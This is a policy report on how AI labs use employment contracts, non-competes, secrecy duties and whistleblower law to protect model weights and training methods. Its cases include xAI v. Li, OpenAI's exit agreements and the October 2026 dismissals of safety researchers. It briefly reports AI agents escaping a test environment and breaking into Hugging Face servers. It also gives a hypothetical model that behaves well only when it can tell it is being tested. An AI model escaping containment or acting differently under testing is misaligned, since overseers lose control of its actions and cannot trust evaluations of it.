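Secrecy clauses remain valid in California, but courts may refuse to enforce one that is too broad. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a securities trader from working in his field. A clause that covered everything Ewa learned about training language models could fail for the same reason. A clause that covered Harrow's unpublished recipes, and expressly excluded general skills and published methods, would be much safer.

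### Contracts signed somewhere else

A lab might try to avoid these rules by choosing another state's law in the contract. Section 925 of California's Labor Code generally stops employers from making people who live and work in California give up its law or its courts. The main exception, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), is for an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. Senior researchers often have lawyers, so the exception could apply to them. Section 16600.5 also makes a non-compete unenforceable wherever and whenever the person signed it.

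Courts outside California don't have to follow its rule against non-competes. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had signed a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law. In 2024 he moved to California to work for a competitor. A federal court in Massachusetts ordered him not to compete anywhere in the United States for a year, and the appeals court in *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024) refused to make an exception for California. Someone who moves to California after resigning can therefore have the non-compete voided by one court and enforced by another. Whichever side sues first has a better chance of getting the court it prefers.

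### The rest of the United States

Most states enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and area, according to Seyfarth. In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide, though existing agreements with senior executives could have stayed in force. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission had no authority to make it. In September 2025, the commission dropped its appeal and turned to challenging individual employers.

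State laws have since diverged. A Florida law that took effect in July 2025 allows non-competes and paid garden leave of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. The employer must give them at least seven days to consider the agreement and tell them in writing that they can consult a lawyer. If an employer asks a court to enforce an agreement that meets the law's conditions, the court must issue a preliminary injunction, and the employee must then show by clear and convincing evidence why the court should lift it.

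Wyoming made most new non-competes void in the same month, with exceptions for executives and managers, and for agreements to the extent that they protect trade secrets. A lab there might still be able to restrict a researcher, because its main reason would be to protect trade secrets.

Four years would be a very long time for an AI researcher. Florida's law doesn't require an employer to prove that its secrets will last that long, so the researcher would still be bound by the restriction after it had stopped protecting much.

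### London and Google DeepMind

English courts treat a non-compete as unenforceable unless the employer has a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets, and the clause goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect it. They judge this by the circumstances when the parties signed. In *Dyson v. Pellerey* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld a twelve-month non-compete against an engineer who wanted to join Tesla, so a year isn't automatically too long for someone who knows technical secrets.

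A court may also enforce part of a badly drafted clause. In *Tillman v. Egon Zehnder* (2019), a six-month non-compete was too wide because it also barred a former recruiter from owning any shares in a competitor. The Supreme Court deleted the offending words and enforced the rest. A court can only delete words, so it won't rewrite a two-year ban as a six-month one.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a lab using non-compete clauses. Former employees anonymously told Business Insider about six-month restrictions for people working on projects such as Gemini and year-long ones for some senior researchers, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some of them spend that time on garden leave at full pay. Google defends its non-competes as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's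 Noncompete Rules* (2025).

If those accounts are right, the length of the restriction depends on seniority and project, which is close to a tiered system. Unlike the SL5 Standard, DeepMind's restrictions target the people who know how to train models. The reports don't show how often the company has gone to court, or whether a restriction has prevented a leak.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, has publicly urged people not to sign such contracts, but Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* notes that someone who needs a steady income may have little choice. A researcher's skills can also become outdated during a year away from a field that changes this quickly.

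In *William Hill v. Tucker* (1998), the English Court of Appeal refused to let an employer keep a senior dealer idle on garden leave during his notice period, because his contract didn't expressly allow it and his skills needed regular use. A London lab should therefore include an express garden leave clause in its contracts and subtract any time spent on leave from the length of the non-compete.

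The UK may tighten its rules on non-competes. In 2023 the previous government proposed a three-month cap that would have left garden leave alone, but it never legislated. In November 2025 its successor published a working paper with several options, including a cap, a complete ban, and a ban below a certain salary, and took comments until February 2026. A cap like the 2023 one would make labs pay for most of the time they want a researcher to stay away, which seems fair.

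Some European countries require employers to pay former staff who are bound by a non-compete. In Germany, a non-compete can last up to two years, and the employer must pay at least half of the person's former earnings throughout.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

Li, one of xAI's first engineers, signed his secrecy agreement in February 2024 and worked on training Grok, the company's main model. According to xAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. On August 1 he signed the exit certificate, which stated that he had searched for and returned everything.

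xAI found the upload on August 11 during a routine review of its security logs. In two meetings that week, by its account, Li admitted with his lawyer present that he had taken files and tried to hide it. He later signed a document giving the company access to his accounts. The password for the most important one was missing. Li had changed it on the day xAI first wrote to him, and his lawyer said he couldn't remember the new one. These are xAI's allegations, and a court hasn't tested them at trial.

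xAI argues that it didn't investigate Li when he left because it relied on the certificate. If so, that reliance did some harm, because the evidence was already in the company's logs. A lab should search a departing employee's recent activity before collecting the signature, starting with the employees who have the most access.

On September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order against Li. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and list every place where he had stored xAI's information. It also barred him from doing any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor, or discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession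 was gone.

This order kept an AI engineer from working for competitors, which a contract in California can't do. To get it, xAI had to present evidence that he had taken something, and the ban was supposed to end once the files were deleted. Even so, it covered nearly his whole profession, and xAI decided when to confirm the deletion. The order is also a weak precedent because Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that there would be a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

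Li also had a strong reason not to cooperate. The FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. He refused to answer many of xAI's questions, invoking the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. A week after the restraining order, Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. So a promise to disclose every copy may be hardest to enforce against someone who has stolen something.

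OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. That was a success for xAI against Li, but it weakened xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI, since someone who never started work there could hardly have used stolen code there. Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. On June 15 she dismissed the new version with prejudice because further amendment would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so xAI can't file the claim again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so.

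Lin was concerned that a looser standard could make employers liable whenever they ask candidates about past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling cleared OpenAI but didn't decide whether Li was guilty of anything. A lab may therefore have a quick remedy against a thief but none against the thief's new employer.

### When there is no sign of theft

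Suppose Ewa leaves Harrow for a direct competitor, copies nothing, and takes a nearly identical job. Harrow may argue that she can't help using what she knows. Some US courts accept this argument, called inevitable disclosure. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept a manager out of a new job for several months because he knew his former employer's plans for sports drinks.

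California courts reject the argument. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the Court of Appeal reasoned that accepting it would turn an ordinary secrecy agreement into a non-compete after the fact. Beck Reed Riden adds that just possessing a trade secret isn't misappropriation under California law, even if future use looks likely.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has a similar limit. A judge can't use it to stop someone from taking a job, but can put conditions on the job if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation. The conditions can't be based "merely on the information the person knows". For instance, in 2017 a judge ordered Uber to take Anthony Levandowski off work on lidar, a laser sensor for self-driving cars, because of evidence that he had taken thousands of files from Google's self-driving project. He could have worked on other technology. A restriction on one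 component is easier to justify than the one on Li, which covered all of generative AI.

Harrow can still write to Ewa and her new employer, a competitor, to remind them of her secrecy duties. It can also ask the competitor to keep her off one project for a few months, which the competitor may accept to avoid a lawsuit.

### Why winning in court may not help

A lab that suspects a competitor of using its secrets may be unable to prove it. An outsider can't see which techniques went into a model, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Beck Reed Riden suggest looking for indirect signs. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a former executive's new company demonstrated self-driving features ten weeks after an employee had left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, which helped WeRide get an injunction. This argument is harder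 to make about AI models, because many labs release surprising improvements within weeks of each other.

Damages are also a poor remedy. xAI argued that they would be inadequate on their own because the full harm might be impossible to assess. The claimed value of the secrets also far exceeds Li's means. xAI said they could save a competitor billions of dollars, while Li made $7 million from his share sales. A court can order someone to delete files, but that doesn't remove what they remember. Once an insight becomes public, it is no longer a trade secret, and anyone who had no part in the leak can use it.

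A move abroad can delay enforcement. In 2008, engineers left Motorola's office in Malaysia for Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, and took thousands of technical documents with them. Motorola didn't sue until 2017. It won, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld more than $400 million in trade secret damages, some of them for sales outside the United States. The case shows that US law can reach foreign sales when some of the wrongdoing happens in the United States. But by then Hytera had sold radios based on Motorola's work for years. An AI insight would no longer be useful after a comparable delay.

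Hytera also had business in the United States that it could lose by defying an American court. A foreign lab with no American customers or assets might ignore an American order. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have recognised some American money judgments since 2017, but they would be much less likely to enforce an order restricting an engineer's work, and even less likely if the state owns or protects the lab.

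### Tying money to the promise

Since a lab can't recover leaked information, it may prefer to give people a financial reason to stay or keep quiet. California limits this as well. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't cancel a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. A term that let a lab take back shares from anyone who joined a rival would probably be unenforceable for the same reason.

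In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the court let a company keep restricted shares that a broker lost by resigning before they vested, since he would have lost them wherever he went next. A lab can therefore use shares that vest gradually to encourage staff to stay, as long as it doesn't single out people who leave for competitors.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, is more favourable to employers. Its Supreme Court held in *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024) that a company could enforce an agreement that staff lose share awards if they compete, without a court reviewing whether the restriction was reasonable. A lab could choose Delaware law for its share plan, but for staff in California it would still have to overcome sections 925 and 16600.5.

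Repayment clauses have become harder to use in California. Section 16608, which covers contracts signed since January 2026, generally stops employers from making people pay a debt or penalty because they leave. A lab can still recover part of a signing bonus from someone who quits early, but only under strict conditions, including a two-year limit. Paying people for silence, as in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, raises separate problems because staff must stay free to disclose some information.

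In California, the simplest way for a lab to use money is to make garden leave attractive. If Harrow offers a departing custodian six months at full pay and she accepts, she remains an employee and can't work for a competitor during that time. She can resign whenever she likes, so the offer has to be good enough to keep her.

### What non-competes do to workers and research

The best studies compare places before and after a change in the law. In 1985, Michigan's legislature repealed a ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Relative to the others, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for people with narrow technical specialisms, which many AI researchers have.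 Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that enforcing non-competes also pushed inventors to leave Michigan for states that didn't enforce them. London labs could lose researchers to California in the same way.

Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that the ban raised those workers' mobility by about 11% and the pay of new hires by about 4%.

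Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied changes in how strictly states enforced non-competes and found that an average-sized increase in enforcement reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation at AI labs, which keep many of their best ideas secret. However, Jeffers (2024) used LinkedIn data to show that stronger enforcement reduced departures and new start-ups but raised investment by existing companies in knowledge-intensive industries, perhaps because those companies worried less about losing the people they had trained.

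These studies show that non-competes keep people in their jobs, but none of them measured leaks. A lab might well count lower turnover as a success, since a researcher who stays can't take a training recipe to a competitor. But the same clause keeps her general skills from an employer who could use them lawfully. To defend non-competes on security grounds, a lab would need evidence that they prevent theft as well as ordinary competition, and so far it has none.

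Unenforceable clauses can also keep people in their jobs. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 US workers and found that non-competes were about as common in states that wouldn't enforce them as in states that would. Many workers who had turned down a competitor's offer gave their non-compete as a reason, whether or not a court would have upheld it. The California Legislature cited similar findings when it made the clauses unlawful as well as void, so a lab there can't legally keep a void clause for its deterrent effect.

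### Ruth leaves Harrow

Ruth resigns from Harrow in San Francisco in March and joins a rival lab across the city in April. The following January, she moves abroad to work for a foreign lab. Suppose Harrow, on bad advice, had put all seven restrictions in her agreement and set any time limits at twelve months.

| Clause | At the rival in San Francisco | At the foreign lab |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Holds | Holds on paper but is hard to enforce |
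| Return of materials | Holds | Holds, but Harrow needed to check before she left |
| Notice of a new job | Probably holds if Harrow has no veto | Probably holds, but Harrow has little leverage |
| Publication review | Probably holds for Harrow's secrets | The same, with little practical force |
| Garden leave | Only if she agrees to stay employed | Over, because she has left |
| Non-compete | Void | Void |
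| Ban on foreign-controlled employers | Void, though the rival isn't foreign anyway | Void |

When Ruth resigns, Harrow should cut her access, change every key she has used and search her recent activity. If it finds that she has copied weights, it can ask a federal judge for an order like the one against Li. If it finds nothing, she can start at the rival the next day. If Harrow threatens to enforce the non-compete, she could sue, and Harrow might have to pay her legal fees.

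Ruth may use what she learned about guarding weights in general to set up a server room at the rival, but she may not reproduce Harrow's confidential procedures or reveal weaknesses in its defences. The difference between general knowledge and confidential information won't always be clear, and a careful exit interview is Harrow's best chance to give her examples.

Her move abroad worries Harrow more, but the law gives it less help with that. Moving doesn't make the void clauses enforceable. The foreign lab may want to know how Harrow splits its keys, or which of her old colleagues has money problems, and Harrow would probably never find out that she had told it. US export law might still require a licence before she shares controlled technology, regardless of her contract.

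The results would differ if Harrow had employed her elsewhere. In London, a court would very likely enforce six months of garden leave, and might enforce a non-compete limited to named labs that train similar models. A ban on working for any foreign-controlled employer would almost certainly be too wide, because it would cover companies that have no use for Harrow's secrets. In Miami, if her salary were high enough, Harrow could keep her away from both labs for up to four years, at least while she stayed within reach of a US court.

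Even an enforceable six-month ban would have expired before Ruth joined the foreign lab. Harrow would protect itself better by changing the keys and procedures she knew and by making sure she could never copy the weights alone.

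## What must staff stay free to say?

Secrecy is the main promise Ruth would still have to keep at both of her new employers, but a US lab can't lawfully use it to stop staff from reporting certain dangers or crimes to the authorities. Most of these protections cover only reports to government bodies. Much of the expertise on AI risk is in non-profits and universities, and staff usually need the lab's permission to take a concern there.

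Suppose Ewa, the researcher at the invented lab Harrow, finds that a new model behaves well only when it can tell someone is testing it, and Harrow decides to release it anyway. Her secrecy agreement covers the test results. If she asks a specialist at a foreign university whether she has misread them, she may have to report the contact. If she writes a paper, publication review can delay it until after the release. Each duty has a sound security reason, because the results could reveal how Harrow trains its models, but together the duties let Harrow decide whether anyone outside hears of the problem.

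### Reports an agreement can't block

| Law | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, January 2026) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
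| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | All employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, May 2016) | Any individual, including contractors | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US, 2011) | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
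| National Labor Relations Act (US, 1935) | Most employees below supervisor level | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions and often the press |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Workers, former workers, applicants and contractors | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |

SB 53 is the only US law in the table written for AI labs, but it covers fewer people than its purpose suggests. It lets the safety team report a "catastrophic risk" even if nobody has broken a law. This is roughly a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ewa researches training methods, so she probably isn't covered, although she could easily be the first to notice the problem. Contractors aren't covered. The largest developers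 must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Ewa would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires her to suspect a breach of law. SB 53 indirectly helps her meet that requirement. If Harrow skipped a test that its published safety framework promised, it has broken state law and she can tell the Attorney General. However, section 1102.5 makes an exception for employers' rules on trade secrets. Harrow could argue that she may report the skipped test but may not attach the training recipe.

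The Defend Trade Secrets Act partly fills that gap. If Ewa gives the recipe to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, she isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law. The immunity doesn't expressly cover breach of contract claims, so a lab's agreement should rule them out. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the material. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee about confidential information, or refer there to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

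The SEC's rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards. BlueLinx, a building products distributor, had paid $265,000 in 2016, partly because departing staff had to notify its lawyers before disclosing confidential information. A lab's contact rule could have the same defect if it made staff report every conversation with an official. But the SEC rule would help Ewa only if the disclosure concerned a possible securities violation, such as Harrow misleading its investors about the tests.

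Labour law is the US rule most likely to protect a conversation with a reporter, but only if it concerns working conditions, such as pay, workloads or how closely the lab monitors its staff. A danger to the public isn't a working condition in itself. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer may not even offer ordinary staff exit terms with broad secrecy and non-disparagement clauses. The board's rulings tend to change with its membership, so a lab should check that this one still stands before relying on it.

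Staff in the EU have more freedom to speak. They can report directly to a public authority, and nobody can make them sign away that right. They can go public if the authority doesn't act within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the disclosure meets the directive's conditions. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports about the AI Act. UK law voids any clause that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can concern a danger to someone's health or safety even if no law covers that danger.

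The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bring US law closer to this. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still a bill at the start of 2026. It would protect current and former staff and contractors who report to their managers, federal authorities or Congress, but not those who message an outside safety researcher. The protection would cover reports of a serious danger to public safety or national security, or of a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology. A lab couldn't use a contract to waive those rights.

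### OpenAI's exit agreements

By May 2024, several safety researchers had left OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling future systems. The commentary *openai exodus*, posted on the forum LessWrong, treats their departures as part of a larger pattern. Few of those who left said much about why.

Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on May 17 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many staff, that equity was worth far more than their salary.

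Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had resigned that April and refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued that equity at roughly $1.7 million.

The day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. She also reported that the company had given some people seven days to sign the exit papers.

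Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, and removed those terms from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its former staff had signed non-disparagement terms and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

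OpenAI got departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause by threatening to take away something they had already earned, and the threat worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. The clause was also a poor security measure, because a secrecy agreement already covered training methods and weights. It mostly stopped people from voicing opinions and discussing public facts.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower awards and get consent before speaking to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

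### Three dismissals in October 2026

The second case began with a breach that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

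On September 1, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the security team called three safety researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and dismissed them on October 1.

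OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

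The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source for The Information, and add that the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies could share. Each also describes a separate situation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
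- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning visible. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

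Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the leak, because OpenAI hasn't published the rules it says the researchers broke, and the researchers' account is untested. Free Press Journal mentions disappearing messages, which are a fair worry for a security team because it can't check afterwards what someone sent. But the letter makes a serious complaint that doesn't depend on who is right. If conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, the remaining staff can't tell what they may say to an evaluator. A written list of what Korbak could tell METR, and through which channels, would have given either OpenAI a clear breach to cite or Korbak a clear defence.

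An employee who has written to the Attorney General from their phone may feel unable to refuse the phone checks, even though section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages. The section makes an exception for messages reasonably believed to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

The law might not help the three much. None of the US laws in the table clearly covers what they told METR and Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority. Their warnings to their own managers may be better protected, since all three worked on safety and may well count as covered employees under SB 53. But they would have to show that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal.

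On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter contained 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. It also described two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast. Those warnings stayed inside the company, as a strict secrecy rule would require, and did not prevent the breach.

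### Evaluators with employee-like access

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back its work with METR. In November, OpenAI instead announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

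Anthropic announced its own arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

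The first results show how much a right to redact can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real security reason, since the same details would help a foreign lab. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives.

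METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to take METR's word. They have to trust METR on a good deal, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An assessment of something other than research methods might need fewer redactions.

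METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the kind of ban on working for competitors that a lab might put in its staff agreement would end the arrangement. Instead, the labs need a barrier between METR's teams, or at least a promise that nobody will carry one lab's methods to the other. The foreign contact rule could apply to evaluators much as it does to staff, as long as it exempts their contacts with regulators.

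### Drafting the exception

Harrow's agreement could start with a paragraph like this:

> Nothing in this agreement stops you from reporting a suspected breach of law, or a serious danger to the public, to a government authority or your own lawyer. You don't need Harrow's permission, and you don't have to tell Harrow. This applies to the secrecy, contact reporting and publication terms as well.

The last two sentences matter because the duties overlap. An official at the EU's AI Office is a foreign official, so an ordinary foreign contact rule would require Ewa to tell Harrow that she was talking to its regulator.

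The agreement should then cover the people whom the law leaves out.

| Recipient | What Ewa may share | Does she need permission? |
|---|---|---|
| A government authority or her own lawyer | Whatever the law protects, and any serious danger to the public | No |
| An evaluator named in the agreement | Safety findings and the evidence for them, without weights or complete training recipes | No, the agreement gives it in advance |
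| Another outside researcher | A summary that Harrow has cleared | Yes, with an answer in ten working days |
| A reporter | Opinions, public facts and whatever labour law protects | No, but Harrow's secrets stay secret |
| An official authorised to receive classified information | Classified material | The government's rules decide, and Harrow can't waive them |

The second row would have mattered most in October. Named recipients give staff somewhere to take a concern about conduct that breaks no law, and they let Harrow check in advance that the recipient can store the material safely. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for something similar, an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

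Staff need a separate way to report evidence that contains weights or training methods. Ewa can tell the authority what she found and where the files are, and the authority can then demand them from Harrow or inspect them on Harrow's premises. Harrow should promise to preserve the files once it learns of a report. An anonymous reporter could give copies to an officer who answers to the board, so that her manager never learns her name.

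Without a deadline, a reviewer can block a request indefinitely by not answering it. If Harrow doesn't answer within the ten days, the request could go to a board member, who would have five more. After that, staff should be able to treat silence as permission to share a safety finding, but never to release weights. The reviewer should also have to name the secret that each cut protects, and should not be allowed to remove criticism.

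### Can a thief use the exception?

A security officer might object that every exception to confidentiality could be used to leak secrets. Someone caught copying a training recipe could claim they meant to send it to a regulator. Even an honest report creates another copy of the information, possibly on a less secure system. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency.

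The objection applies most to large sets of files and least to ordinary reports. Ewa can explain that Harrow skipped a test without handing over any model weights. A spy also gains little from the exception, because it covers only named recipients and a foreign intelligence service won't be one of them. Harrow can still log large downloads and investigate them.

Courts haven't accepted a bare claim of whistleblowing either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee took boxes of documents and a laptop, gave the documents to his lawyer, and argued that the Defend Trade Secrets Act made him immune. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim at that stage, because nothing yet showed which documents he had taken or whether he had used them only to report wrongdoing. It ordered him to return them. The ruling should reassure a lab, but an honest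 employee could also face months of litigation before a court accepts the defence. That is another reason to give staff a way to report concerns without taking files home.

Secrecy can also hide weak security. OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later said on a podcast that OpenAI had also held a memo to board members against him, in which he warned that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its key secrets. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Whichever account is right, a lab needs such warnings to protect its weights, and staff are less likely to give them if they think a memo to the board could get them fired.

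## What can governments impose that an employment contract cannot?

The US government's rules for people who handle classified information are much like the SL5 Standard's rules for lab staff. Both groups must report foreign contacts, disclose outside work and keep secrets after they leave. But the government has far more power over anyone who refuses or lies. It can investigate and prosecute them, and withdraw their access with little risk that a court will restore it. It can also ban former staff from certain jobs, even in California, where an employer's own ban would be void.

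Labs can't simply borrow these powers. Most of them come with classified information, and a lab's model weights normally aren't classified.

### Investigators and criminal penalties

The SL5 Standard bases its private questionnaire on the SF-86, the form people fill in when they apply for a government clearance. A deliberate lie on the SF-86 can bring up to five years in prison, while a lie on a lab's form will normally get the person fired. The lab also has to discover the lie using only the records open to a private company, whereas federal investigators can search intelligence and police files as well.

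The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the US rulebook for companies that handle classified information, allows agencies to require lie detector tests if their own policies permit it. A 1988 federal law generally bars private employers from requiring these tests, except in cases such as an investigation into a specific theft. Labs may lose little from this restriction, because the tests can fail many innocent people. In 2003 the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, calculated the results of testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail, or 200 for each spy caught.

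Before getting access, a cleared person signs a secrecy agreement with the US government, not with their employer. Disclosing national defence information without authority is also a crime that can bring up to ten years in prison per offence, and passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence.

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord, got 15 years in November 2024. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, got a year minus one day. The charges and the harm differed, so the sentences aren't strictly comparable. But the economic espionage charges against Ding failed for lack of evidence that he meant to help a foreign government, which prosecutors didn't have to show in Teixeira's case.

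### Why courts rarely restore a clearance

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a US Navy base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a security clearance, citing convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, two earlier gun convictions he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

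In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held five to three that the board couldn't review whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. The board could check whether the job required one, whether the Navy had refused it and followed the proper procedure, and whether Egan could have moved to a less sensitive post. Under the opinion, nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and officials should refuse one in cases of doubt. They may also refuse for reasons unrelated to a person's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

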